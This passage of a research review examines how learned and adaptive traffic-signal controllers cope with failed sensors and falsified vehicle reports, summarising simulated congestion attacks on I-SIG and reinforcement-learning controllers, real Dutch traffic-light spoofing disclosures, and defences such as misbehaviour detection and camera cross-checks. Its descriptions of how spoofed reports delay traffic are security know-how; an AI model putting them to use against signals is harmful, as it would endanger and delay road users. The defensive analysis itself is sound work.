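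Switching to the timetable also looks more valuable than any of the six remedies, at least for DQN. The untreated controller was slower than the timetable in 19 of the 40 dead-detector cases, and the best remedy made it faster than the timetable in only three of those. In the other 21, where the controller was still faster, the best remedy improved it in eight and made it worse in 13. The benchmark's timetable was also crude, giving every phase 30 seconds. A plan tuned to local traffic would probably have beaten the controller more often.

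### Limits of the benchmark

The main limitation is that SUMO is also a simulator. Its detectors fail independently of each other and of the traffic, while real ones can fail together when a cabinet loses power or snow covers several lenses. Simplified assumptions about sensors can also hide delays. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) simulated a junction in Singapore with an adaptive signal algorithm and a realistic model of what lidar, a laser scanner, would detect. In most scenarios, average delay was substantially higher with this model than under either of two simpler assumptions about sensing.

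The benchmark has no pedestrians, so a controller could score well while making people on foot wait a long time to cross. SUMO's vehicles also can't normally crash, because the simulator turns a would-be collision into an emergency stop. The observation tests measure lost time but not injuries.

Each result comes from one training run, although retraining the same controller gives slightly different results. The researchers scored each remedy by averaging its five best evaluations out of up to 100, which favoured the remedies. Even with this advantage, the remedies often lost in the dead-detector tests.

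The benchmark's 18 remedies don't include the diffusion methods DiffLight, RobustLight and MDRC. When sensors failed on two of the four approaches, MDRC beat the timetable more often than the benchmark's remedies did when used with DQN, but MDRC had the advantage of being given information about which readings were bad.

The diffusion methods also handled noise more reliably than missing data. In one of the New York traffic patterns tested in *MDRC*, both RobustLight and MDRC shortened travel times when readings were noisy. When a quarter of the data was missing, MDRC cut the average travel time from 1,321 seconds to 1,287, but RobustLight raised it to 1,377.

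### FuzzyLight in two cities

There is much less evidence from real streets. In *FuzzyLight*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a three-month trial at 22 junctions in two cities. They don't name the cities, but they thank the police of Lanzhou and Qingyang, both in north-west China, for their support. The first author, Mingyuan Li, also led the work on RobustLight and MDRC.

FuzzyLight chooses the phase by a fixed rule, giving the green to the one with the most waiting vehicles. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets only how long the green lasts, within fixed limits. The minimum is the time a pedestrian needs to cross. Radar or cameras measure how far each waiting vehicle is from the stop line. The software divides the last 160 metres of each lane into 8-metre slots and records a 1 for an occupied slot and a 0 for an empty one.

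The protection against noise is a technique called compressed sensing. Instead of sending the ones and zeros themselves, the detector sends weighted sums of them. The controller receives

y = Ax + η

where x is the original data, A is a table of weights that both ends know, and η is the error that creeps in on the way. The controller then looks for the x with the smallest total that fits what it received:

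minimise Σ|xᵢ|, subject to ‖y − Ax‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest error it expects. Finally, it rounds the answer to whole vehicles, which removes many small errors. In the published settings, a junction with 12 lanes sends 20 sums for every 12 original values, so the message also carries spare information that helps to correct mistakes.

FuzzyLight worked well in simulation. In one Jinan traffic pattern, noise raised its average travel time from 254 seconds to 264, compared with a rise from 274 to 312 for MaxPressure and from 282 to 354 for the learned controller CoLight. With five times the noise, FuzzyLight's average was 329 seconds, still well below the 428 seconds of fixed-time control. The New York results are harder to interpret because CoLight's average travel time was shorter with noise (1,225 seconds) than with clean data (1,700 seconds). It had probably not learned to control that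 network properly.

However, compressed sensing corrects only errors that arise between the detector and the controller. If a snow-covered camera misses a car, the original data already has a 0 where the car is, and the controller recovers that 0. It would also recover the row of zeros from a dead detector.

The street results cover traffic flow. The table shows the change from the timings that human experts had set.

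| Time of day | Throughput, first city | Throughput, second city | Stops, first city | Stops, second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | +36% | +24% | −46% | −38% |
| Normal daytime | +22% | +37% | −11% | −4% |
| Off-peak | +3% | +5% | −48% | −50% |

The first city had 4 of the junctions and the second had 18.

The drop in stops is plausible, but the throughput figures are puzzling. Over several hours, a junction can't pass more vehicles than arrive. Better signals can raise throughput at peak times by clearing a queue that would otherwise keep growing, but throughput in the second city rose by 37% in normal daytime hours, while stops fell by only 4%. The study compared a three-month trial with one month of expert timings, so traffic volume may have changed between the two periods.

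The evidence that FuzzyLight resists noise comes from simulation, and the field results don't show how it handled bad data. Li and colleagues mention that weather and network problems can delay or disconnect real sensors, but they don't report how often this happened or compare travel with and without such events. The city authorities required the system to resist noise, and for safety reasons they allowed a comparison only with the existing signal timings.

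The nine-hour run with real radars in *MDRC* leaves a similar gap. Al Rafi and colleagues also point out that when a system is built for one site and tested as a whole, it is hard to tell which of its fixes helped.

### Controllers that use language models

Some researchers have let large language models choose signal phases directly. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) argue that these models are too slow for decisions needed in under a second. They also warn that a model may produce false information and, for example, give green time to a blocked approach.

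Their own design keeps a conventional adaptive controller in charge of the lights. When a crash or roadworks disrupts a junction, the language model receives the time, place and type of the incident and adjusts some of the controller's settings. For example, if a crash blocks part of the road, the model can lower the saturation flow, which is the rate at which traffic can leave a lane during a green light. The controller then calculates new timings. The model draws on a database of past incident reports, and a second step checks its answers.

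Wei and colleagues tested this with two adaptive controllers in four simulated cases, and report better efficiency and reliability during incidents. Those tests don't establish how a language-model controller handles failed sensors. In this design, the conventional controller still gets its queue lengths from detectors, so correcting the saturation flow would not reveal a queue that a failed detector had missed.

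The incident description can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues assume it is available, either from software that interprets camera images or from reports by drivers and passengers. If it reported a crash in a lane that was actually open, the model could lower that lane's saturation flow, and the controller would plan for less capacity than the road has.

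## Falsified reports to traffic signals

Someone who falsifies a report can tailor the error to the decision the signal controller is about to make, whereas the errors produced by failed loop detectors and snow-covered cameras are unrelated to that decision.

Suppose a controller gives a green light to the longer of two queues. An error of two cars changes nothing if the queues are 12 and 3 cars long, but it can reverse the decision if they are 8 and 7. A noisy detector makes such errors at random, mostly when they don't matter and often in a harmless direction. A person at the junction could falsify reports only when the queues are nearly equal, and always in the same direction. This might cause much more delay than the noisy detector, even with a smaller average error. Good results with random noise are therefore weak evidence that a controller can cope with deliberate falsification.

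A falsified report can also look normal. A person who invents the data can keep it within the range that the standard checks accept.

In Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework* (2019), Feng, a researcher at the University of Michigan, distinguishes tampering with the signal controller from tampering with its data. The first normally means opening the cabinet at the roadside. Feng considers the second more realistic, especially once vehicles send their own reports by radio. Most existing signals get their readings from fixed detectors over a private wired network, which is harder for an outsider to reach. (Defects in the controller's own software are a separate problem.)

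### One dishonest vehicle

The best-known study of false vehicle reports concerns the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. I-SIG uses the positions and speeds that connected vehicles broadcast to plan the order and length of green lights. It calculates the plan with the least expected delay and is not a learned controller. It cut total delay by 26.6% in tests, and its developers have run it at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California.

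In the 2018 paper *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues simulated the effects of one vehicle near a junction sending false data about itself. They assumed that its messages carried a valid digital signature. A signature shows which device sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the vehicle's reported location is correct.

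With every vehicle connected and I-SIG in its default configuration, one vehicle sending false reports raised total delay by an average of 68.1%. The researchers meant this as an upper limit, since they tried every option for each snapshot of traffic and kept the most harmful. When they limited the choice to a few seconds, as on a real street, the average was still 68.0%.

That is enough to cancel the benefit of the system. If a junction has 100 hours of delay without I-SIG, it has 73.4 with it, and

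73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4

so traffic ends up 23.4% worse off than if the city had never installed the system. The calculation joins a test result for I-SIG to a simulation of a generic junction, so the 23.4% is a rough indication rather than a measurement.

### Why one vehicle mattered so much

Chen and colleagues traced most of a single vehicle's influence on I-SIG to a shortage of computing power. I-SIG typically plans for more than 100 vehicles at a time, so one vehicle should hardly affect the result.

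The planning method is designed to look far enough ahead to serve every vehicle, but it has to finish within the shortest permitted green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, on a small roadside computer. The developers told the researchers that planning even a little further ahead took more than three seconds, which left too little margin. They had also found that they lost little by stopping early. The researchers confirmed this, finding that with honest reports the short plans caused only 6.5% more delay than longer ones.

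A short plan gives each movement only one green. The software first minimizes the number of unserved vehicles and then minimizes delay, so it tries to fit every reported vehicle into that green, even if this delays other drivers far more than it saves. With a longer plan, the software can leave a hard-to-fit vehicle for the next green. Using a longer plan reduced the average damage from 68.1% to 11.5%.

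The developers' choice was reasonable for honest traffic, and tests with honest traffic would not have revealed the problem.

### Guesses about vehicles that send nothing

The other weakness is in how I-SIG accounts for vehicles without the equipment. Until at least 95% of vehicles are connected, its planning is much less effective if it ignores the rest, so it uses reports from connected vehicles to estimate where the others are. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching 95% would take 25 to 30 years.

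One report can affect the estimate for many vehicles that send nothing that could contradict it. A false report can make the planning software count traffic that doesn't exist and give it green time at the expense of real drivers.

To measure this, the researchers filmed a real junction for an hour, counted its traffic by hand and recreated it in a simulator. One vehicle sent false reports throughout the simulated hour. The table shows how much the most effective falsification they found for each case increased total delay.

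| Share of vehicles connected | Short plans | Longer plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Longer plans almost solve the problem when every vehicle reports, but they make it much worse when some don't. They let the system leave a vehicle for a later green, which protects it when every vehicle reports but otherwise allows it to postpone the same real vehicles repeatedly. A city that responded to the 68.1% figure by buying faster roadside computers to compute longer plans could be more vulnerable to falsified reports for decades.

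In the simulations with longer plans and unconnected vehicles, left-turn queues outgrew their lanes and blocked traffic going straight. In one run, this began after about 19 minutes. From then on, about 22% of arriving vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took 28 seconds.

Queues can also spread to other junctions. Feng describes a simulation of a real six-junction corridor, calibrated with evening peak traffic. Falsified data for one movement at one junction raised delay across the network by about 200%. The queue spread to three neighbouring junctions on the main road and blocked a side street. The researchers had searched for the most damaging location, so false data elsewhere would have done less harm.

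The harm in all these simulations was delay. The false reports changed which movements I-SIG favoured and for how long, but its signal plans kept their yellow and all-red times. As defences, Chen and colleagues suggest planning methods designed for mixed traffic, faster roadside computers and checking vehicle reports against the road's own sensors.

### Drivers who cheat to save time

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker wanted to cause a jam. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), Qu, Tang and Ma assumed instead that the attackers wanted to shorten their own trips.

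The simulation used a road network from Monaco with 30 signal-controlled junctions. Learned controllers ran the signals using only reports from vehicles, and they treated every report as true. Of the 493 vehicles, 30 belonged to a group that sent false reports to shorten its members' trips. The group had no information about how the controllers made decisions, so it used reinforcement learning to find out which false reports worked.

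The group's average waiting time fell by 92.5%, from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while the average for everyone else rose from 25.3 seconds to 40.9. In total, the 30 cheating vehicles saved about seven minutes and the other 463 lost about two hours.

The loss to other drivers is the less certain of the two results. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with different groups of cheating vehicles, and the average wait had a standard deviation of 12.6 seconds for other vehicles and 0.2 seconds for the group. The group did well every time, but how much other drivers lost depended heavily on which vehicles were cheating.

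The vehicles could get most of the reduction in waiting time without learning. When all 30 always sent the most extreme false report the experiment allowed, they waited 2.0 seconds on average. Random false reports reduced their average wait to 3.1 seconds. Learning added coordination, which mattered because two vehicles in the group that approach the same junction from different streets compete for the same green light.

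That competition also limits how much each vehicle gains. As the group grew from 5 vehicles to 30, the total time saved rose but the saving per vehicle fell. If the trend continued, drivers would gain little from cheating once most of them did it, but by then the controllers' information would be too unreliable to be of much use.

Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification of connected vehicles, detection of abnormal reports and frequent changes to the controller's decision rule. They reason that a group would need a long time to learn each new rule, since a third of the training in their experiment would take at least a year on real roads. Changing the rule would help against a group that has to learn it, but would do much less against one that sends the same extreme report every time. That strategy came within a second of the best result without any learning.

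### How much the attacker needs to know

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tested whether an attacker needs inside knowledge of the controller. If attackers did need it, a city could protect itself by keeping the software secret. The test used a simulation of one junction, based on a real one in Cologne, where a learned controller used reports from vehicles to choose among eight signal phases every ten seconds. The attacker could falsify reports from only one of the four approaches.

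The table shows the average waiting time in seconds for different levels of knowledge, with the same limit on how far the reports could differ from the truth.

| Knowledge behind the false reports | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No false reports | 5.3 |
| None, reports varied at random | 9.8 |
| None, reports with a consistent aim | 17.5 |
| Traffic on one approach, and the lights | 15.4 |
| Traffic on all approaches, and the lights | 16.7 |
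| The controller's internal workings | 17.0 |

The figure for internal workings comes from a separate set of runs, in which the attacker who knew one approach reached 16.4 seconds. The attacks with a consistent aim differed little in the harm they did, and the attacker who knew nothing did at least as much as the one who could examine the neural network. Random reports did much less harm.

The researchers also adapted a published method that falsifies reports only at moments it classifies as critical. With this controller, it identified very few such moments, so it falsified reports for only about 4% of decisions and left the average wait unchanged. They note that the method might be more effective with other settings.

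The attacker's knowledge of the controller did make a difference when the researchers no longer limited the false reports to ones a person at the roadside could send. With full knowledge of the controller and freedom to change any of its inputs, the attacker raised the average wait to about 56 seconds. The damage therefore depended mainly on which data the attacker could change.

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness is the reporting channel rather than the controller's decision rule. The controller responded to the reports as it had been trained to, giving the falsified approach 66% of the green time instead of 46%. Vehicles on the other three approaches waited 14.8 seconds instead of 3.2. A different decision rule that relied on the same reports would have the same problem in some form, because a controller has to respond to reported traffic to be useful.

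The decision rule still affects how much damage the attack does. The researchers trained five more controllers by the same method, and the same attack raised their average waits to between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds, less than in the main experiment. All five got worse, which supports the conclusion about the channel, but the differences between them suggest that training can reduce the damage. The attack also worked when the researchers raised or lowered traffic by 20%.

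Even under attack, the learned controller kept the average wait well below the 38.9 seconds under fixed-time control at the same junction. When the researchers allowed twice as much falsification, the average wait rose to about 27 seconds. Switching to fixed-time control would therefore have lengthened the average wait here, whereas false reports made I-SIG perform worse than the conventional control it replaced. But with honest data the learned controller's average wait was 5.3 seconds, so far below 38.9 that the fixed timings may have suited this junction badly.

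The experiment covers one junction and one type of learned controller. Like Qu and colleagues' experiment, it represents a city that relies on vehicle reports alone, with no independent detectors to check them against. If a junction also has loop detectors or cameras and the software uses them, an attacker controls less of the data the software receives.

### Weaknesses in equipment on the street

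Security researchers have also found ways to send false data to equipment already in use. They publicly disclosed the three cases below, and the makers or authorities responded in very different ways.

In the first case, wireless vehicle sensors made by the US company Sensys Networks did not adequately check new software before accepting it, and they sent their data without encryption. Someone could therefore disable a sensor or make its data inaccurate. ICS-CERT's *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, credits Cesar Cerrudo of the security firm IOActive with discovering these flaws.

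ICS-CERT expected limited effects on traffic. A disabled sensor might return the junction to preset timings, and false data might have a limited influence on the lights. ICS-CERT judged that an attack would take a high level of skill and knew of no public tools for one. Sensys Networks issued software updates, including one for an older model, that encrypted the sensors' software downloads and authenticated their data.

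Feng saw what appears to be the same case as more serious, writing that false data from such sensors could cause severe congestion and increase the risk of crashes. Neither source reports a measurement. The harm probably depends on the controller that receives the data. Actuated control limits it with a maximum green, but a false report can affect much more in I-SIG, where software plans the whole junction around it.

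The second case involves Dutch smartphone apps that send traffic lights a signal when a cyclist is approaching. DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reports that Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, of the security company Zolder, made lights respond to cyclists who weren't there. Neelen told the broadcaster NOS that the lights "did not check if we were who we were supposed to be". Ten local councils had installed the system, and van Duijn thought the flaw might affect more than a hundred lights.

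Talking Traffic, a partnership of local authorities and app makers, took the apps offline for improvement. A spokeswoman said the flaw could not have created danger by giving more than one direction a green light, but this did not rule out delays. Neelen thought someone could disrupt a junction by reporting cyclists who weren't there on several approaches, though he and van Duijn hadn't tried it. He said posing as an ambulance would be more serious, but they had found no way to do it.

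Four years later, another Dutch researcher, Alwin Peppels, did something similar with an older system. Since 2005, ambulances, fire engines and buses in the Netherlands have been able to request priority at traffic lights by short-range radio. Peppels found that he could imitate such a request and turn a red light green from a distance. Heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030* reports that he presented the work at a conference in The Hague on 2 October 2024 and that the method could affect several junctions at once.

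A signal doesn't weigh a false priority request against other traffic the way it weighs a false queue. Emergency priority exists to override the normal order, so even a junction with simple, predictable rules will act on a false request. Replacing those rules with learned software would not remove the problem.

Replacing the vulnerable equipment also takes much longer than a software update. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of lights are affected, but that newer types, which work differently, are not vulnerable. The authorities expect to finish replacing the old equipment in 2030. The vulnerable receivers are often in separate boxes, so crews don't have to take down the lights, but the cost is still considerable. According to a Computable blog post by a director of a company that sells connections for such devices, the replacement began in 2016, long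 before Peppels's disclosure.

Peppels's published result shows that he could turn lights green on request. It does not show that he could turn every light green at once, the chaotic scenario imagined in the same post. A signal controller normally stops conflicting traffic and completes the clearance interval before it grants priority.

Emergency priority is moving to the newer internet-based system. Security Management's *Slimme verkeerslichten helpen de brandweer sneller en veiliger op weg* describes a project, commissioned by the Dutch infrastructure ministry, that gives fire engines early green lights through Talking Traffic. Neelen's remark about ambulances therefore matters more than it did in 2020. A new system can check credentials, which the old radio system could not, but the lights controlled by the cyclist apps did not check them, even though those apps were also new.

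### Malicious use on real streets

None of these studies and disclosures documents anyone maliciously using falsified reports to control signals on a public road. The attacks on I-SIG and on learned controllers took place in simulators. The Dutch researchers changed real lights, but to expose the flaws. heise online mentions a hobbyist who adapted a gadget to influence traffic lights in North America, but reports no harm. Qu and colleagues cite cyberattacks on cities' cameras and computer networks, and vandals destroyed detectors in England in 2026, but neither involved falsified traffic data.

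The lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring. ICS-CERT's statement that it knew of no public tools dates from 2014 and covers one manufacturer. The most worrying experiments combined connected vehicles with learned controllers, which are still rare on real streets, so there has been little to attack. A small falsification might also go unnoticed. An extra ten seconds of waiting on three approaches is hard to tell from the delays of a busy afternoon, and a city without an independent record of its traffic would have little reason to investigate.

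## Detecting falsified reports

Traffic signals that rely on reports from vehicles can check for false ones by verifying who sent each report, checking whether its content is possible, and comparing it with camera or loop data from the junction. If a false report passes these checks, the controller can still limit its effect on the lights.

### What a certificate proves

A connected vehicle signs its messages with a secret key. It also sends a certificate, in which an authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to an approved device. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message on the way. *V2N2X security, privacy, and data quality* (2025), by the industry association 5GAA, compares the certificate to a passport and the signature to a seal on the contents.

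Certificates keep out anyone without an approved device, but *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't show that a message is true. The false reports in the I-SIG study carried valid signatures, and a vehicle with a faulty satellite receiver also signs the wrong positions it reports.

Vehicles sign their messages with short-lived pseudonym certificates, which they request using a long-term credential, as ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls* sets out. A single permanent certificate would let anyone with a radio track a car. Changing certificates protects drivers' privacy, but it also makes it harder to link several false reports to one vehicle.

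Reports sent over the mobile network can pass through the servers of a car maker or app company. 5GAA argues that these companies don't need to sign each message because they know each other and have contracts. Recipients then rely on the company to catch false reports from its own users. 5GAA suggests that the company compare information from different users before passing it on.

### Checking whether a report is possible

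After verifying the signature, the receiver can look for contradictions. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), the current European standard, sorts these checks into five classes. "Misbehaviour" here includes false messages from faulty equipment as well as deliberately false ones.

| What the receiver compares the message with | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Physical limits | The speed is too high for that type of vehicle |
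| The sender's earlier messages | The position changes faster than the speed allows |
| A map of the surroundings | The position is inside a building |
| The receiver's own sensors | Radar puts the vehicle somewhere else |
| Other kinds of message, or other senders | Two vehicles claim the same spot |

If a car reports a speed of 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) and one second later reports a position 60 metres further on, at least one of those values must be wrong. But someone who invents a whole trip can make the speeds and positions agree and place every position on a road. It is harder to make the trip agree with radar readings and other vehicles' messages, because the sender doesn't control them.

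ETSI expects that machine learning may eventually replace some of these fixed rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) attempts this. (V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", means messages between vehicles and their surroundings.) The paper tests its detector on VeReMi, a public set of simulated messages, using false positions, random speeds and messages that were accurate but late. None of these errors is designed to change what a traffic signal does next, so even an excellent score would not show that the detector protects a junction.

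Gaber and colleagues note that the VeReMi dataset and its successor contain recorded messages, so the receiver's decisions cannot affect the traffic. A detector's score on these datasets measures how many false messages it catches, but the delay that missed messages cause matters more for a traffic signal.

### From a suspicious message to a revoked certificate

A vehicle or roadside unit that detects misbehaviour can report it to a misbehaviour authority. Under the ETSI standard, the report must include the original message and identify the check that message failed, so that the authority can verify the accusation independently. The authority then decides how to respond, and can revoke the sender's certificates by adding them to a list sent to other devices. Those devices then stop trusting messages signed with the revoked certificates.

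An investigation starts as reports accumulate. The authority needs to know whether ten reports concern one car or ten, but the pseudonyms exist to hide this. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the US design, in which the authority can find out but needs several other bodies to cooperate to revoke a car's credentials.

Reporting and revocation take time. ETSI states that reporting is not a real-time process, and a car may upload its report from the owner's Wi-Fi or at a garage. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) gives a week as an example of how long detection and remedy can take. In one I-SIG simulation, queues began to block the junction after about 19 minutes. Revocation can therefore keep an attacker from returning later, but it comes too late to prevent the initial congestion.

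The standards for reporting are now largely in place, while the rules for acting on reports are not:

- **Europe.** In 2020, according to *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020), European rules provided for revoking the certificates of authorities but not those of vehicles. ETSI has since standardised the reports, revised that standard in January 2026, and published *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024). But the European certificate policy that ETSI cites leaves the requirements for a reporting system to a future release.
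- **United States.** SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies the format of a report and outlines the system around it. Several companies already issue certificates for vehicles on real roads, according to the ITS Joint Program Office's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*. However, 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* finds that North America has no common published policy for running these services, and that the policies some providers wrote for themselves are incomplete.

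INTEGRITY Security Services (2020) announced that vehicle and roadside units at a US government research centre had completed the whole chain, from detecting and reporting misbehaviour to receiving a list that revoked the misbehaving device. The company was describing its own product and gave no error rates. *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures* (Wille, Skytterholm and Meland, 2025) found that few certificate systems for connected vehicles were operating in Europe, although Austria and Germany had made notable progress.

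How to choose a penalty is also unsettled. 5GAA lists the options as doing nothing, updating the device, or suspending it, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had specified when to use each one. In its example ratings, a missed green light counts as low impact. Someone who lengthened the queues at one junction for weeks would get a low overall rating, although 5GAA also lists malicious intent as a reason for suspension.

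### Comparing vehicles with the road

Cameras at a junction provide independent evidence for checking vehicles' reports. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2023) used this evidence to protect I-SIG from the false reports that Chen and colleagues had devised. The two research teams overlap.

The difficulty is range. A traffic camera can track vehicles up to about 100 metres away, while the radio picks up vehicles more than 300 metres away. Shen and colleagues cover the gap with a regularity of traffic flow, which is that drivers keep a fairly predictable distance from the car in front:

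distance = vτ + d

where v is the speed, τ a reaction time and d the spacing when stopped. With a speed of 14 metres per second, a τ of 1.5 seconds and a d of 7 metres, the distance is 28 metres. If the camera shows a car 90 metres from the junction, the next car in that lane should be at about 118 metres. The software works outwards in this way, from cars it can see to cars it can't, and gives each connected vehicle a suspicion score. In most cases the score is the difference between the reported and the expected position.

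Vehicles without radio equipment cause errors in the calculation when they are beyond the camera's range. The software therefore waits a few seconds for some of them to come into view and then infers their earlier positions.

The false vehicle had the highest score in 89–93% of the signal plans that the attacker tried to influence, and it was always among the top five. But honest drivers who change lanes also break the spacing rule and score highly. So the software recalculates the signal plan without each of the five highest-scoring vehicles in turn, and flags a vehicle if removing it cuts the predicted total delay by more than a set percentage. For example, if the plan predicts 1,000 seconds of delay with a vehicle and 850 without it, the 15% drop is far more than one ordinary car among a hundred should cause.

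This second step makes the alarm depend on how much a false report changes the delay, so a report that barely changes it passes but does little damage. The step might also let through drivers who cheat for a small gain, as in Qu and colleagues' experiment, if the delay they add for everyone else stays below the threshold.

The table shows the share of falsified plans that the detector caught in simulation at different false alarm rates. Both rates are per signal plan, and each plan uses the latest reports from all connected vehicles.

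| False alarms | All vehicles connected | 75% connected | 50% connected | 25% connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| 5% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 85.6% |
| 3% | 100% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 82.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| None | 100% | 61.6% | 0.5% | 0% |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the results at a 7% false-alarm rate, where detection is at least 95% throughout. That rate is high for a traffic signal. Their simulated junction made roughly 60 to 130 plans an hour, so a city would get four to nine false alarms an hour from each junction. At a 1% rate it would get about one an hour from each, but would miss between a fifth and a third of the falsified plans until every vehicle was connected. Detection was perfect with all vehicles connected, but those tests used a different kind of false report, so full connection may not be the only reason.

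Many of the false alarms came from congestion. A driver who stops in an empty lane, waiting to cut into the queue next to it, leads I-SIG to assume the empty lane is full. Removing that driver's report improves the plan, even though the report was true.

The detector performed almost as well when camera errors were three times the normal size, but these were errors in the position and speed of vehicles that the camera had seen. The tests didn't cover a camera that misses vehicles, for example because of snow on its lens, or an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it.

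Speed was less of a problem, because the calculation took at most about 15 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, and plans were at least 22 seconds apart. Running it live, with only six seconds to wait for unconnected vehicles, raised the false-alarm rate by up to 5 percentage points at the same detection rate.

### Looking for the congestion itself

In *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) also worked on I-SIG, but looked for the effect of an attack. One neural network uses an image of the current traffic to predict whether an attack at that moment would probably cause congestion. Another then uses measurements of traffic flow to check whether congestion has followed. If both answers are yes, the system reports an attack.

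The researchers report good accuracy and timeliness, but confirmation comes only after traffic has begun to worsen. Both conditions could also hold on a busy day when nobody has falsified anything.

More recent work covers other kinds of traffic control. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) examines attacks on traffic flow regulation when drivers' behaviour also changes. This case is useful to study because a detector trained on one driving pattern may flag a new one as an attack. The paper also cites earlier work on the conditions under which an attack stays hidden from this type of detector. Better tuning doesn't help under those conditions because the false data fits the detector's model of traffic, so only evidence from another source would expose the attack.

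### Capping one sender's influence

Some false reports will get past any detector, so it makes sense to limit the effect of any single report. When many vehicles measure the same thing, the software can use the median instead of the mean. If nine cars report 50 km/h and one reports zero, the mean falls to 45 but the median stays at 50.

Queues are harder, because each vehicle reports only its own position and the software infers the rest of the queue. A cap could limit each sender to adding two cars to an estimated queue. No single sender could reverse the decision if the queues were 12 and 7 cars long, but one still could if they were 8 and 7. Five vehicles working together could add ten cars. The cap also works only if the software can tell senders apart, and a device with several valid pseudonyms might pass for several vehicles.

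The cap reduces accuracy when reports are genuine. Where one car in ten is connected, a single report from the back of a queue may be the only sign of the nine cars in front, and a cap of two would hide most of that queue. A sensible compromise would be to lift the cap when a loop or camera confirms that the lane is full.

### Proven bounds on a decision

Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that no error up to a given size can change a decision. Unlike testing, the proof also covers errors within that limit that nobody tried.

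Suppose training has produced a controller for which an error of one car, anywhere in the readings, changes the value of any phase by at most L. If the errors add up to no more than ε cars, the best phase can lose at most Lε and its rival can gain at most Lε. The choice is therefore safe as long as

Q(best) − Q(second best) > 2Lε

Suppose the values are 60 and 48 and L is 2. An error of one car can close the gap of 12 by at most 4, so errors of up to two cars can't change the phase. With values of 50 and 48, an error of one car may change it.

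But such near ties are also when a wrong choice costs least, because by the controller's own estimate the two phases are almost equally good. If its estimates are right, one wrong choice costs at most 2Lε. A wrong choice at every decision costs at most

2Lε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. With an L of 2, an error of two cars and the common γ of 0.99, that comes to 800, when the best phase in the example was worth 60. The controller would probably do much better than that, but the proof doesn't establish it.

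Bukharin and colleagues' penalty on abrupt decisions serves a similar purpose, but it doesn't guarantee gradual decisions for every possible reading.

A proof also holds only if the error stays within the limit it assumes. A sender can invent a queue of 20 cars, and a guarantee for errors of up to two cars then does not apply. A cap can supply that limit, so a proof and a cap work better together.

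### What to do with an alarm

Most alarms will be false if falsified reports are rare. Take a detector that catches 95% of false reports and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, and suppose 1 report in 10,000 is false. Among 10,000 reports it catches the false one 95% of the time, and it also flags about 100 true ones. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (dp)

where p is the share of reports that are false, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here that gives 0.01 × 0.9999 / (0.95 × 0.0001), or about 105.

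*Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) assumes a 99.9% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate in its traffic simulation, based on results from data recorded inside cars. Even at these much better rates, a detector would raise ten false alarms for each true one.

The volume of reports also makes false alarms a problem. Vehicles typically broadcast ten times a second, so 100 of them near a junction send 1,000 reports a second. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise ten false alarms a second, too many for an operator to review. If the signal reverted to its timetable at every alarm, it would stay on it permanently.

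Detection is much more reliable if the system waits for repeated flags before acting. Suppose a detector catches 70% of falsified signal plans with 1% false alarms, which is roughly what Shen and colleagues found with some vehicles unconnected. Suppose also that the system acts only if the detector flags the same vehicle in at least three plans out of five. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the system catches 84% of attacks that last for all five plans, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 1 in 100,000. The wait is a few minutes, well short of the 19 minutes the queues took to block the junction. In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, since a driver stuck in the wrong lane may look suspicious several times in a row.

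The response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. After one alarm, the controller can leave the suspect out of the next plan, which Shen and colleagues' software has already calculated. If the alarm was false, the plan omits one car among many. But a car alone on a side street could wait indefinitely, so the controller should still serve that approach if a loop registers a vehicle, or at fixed intervals if there is no loop.

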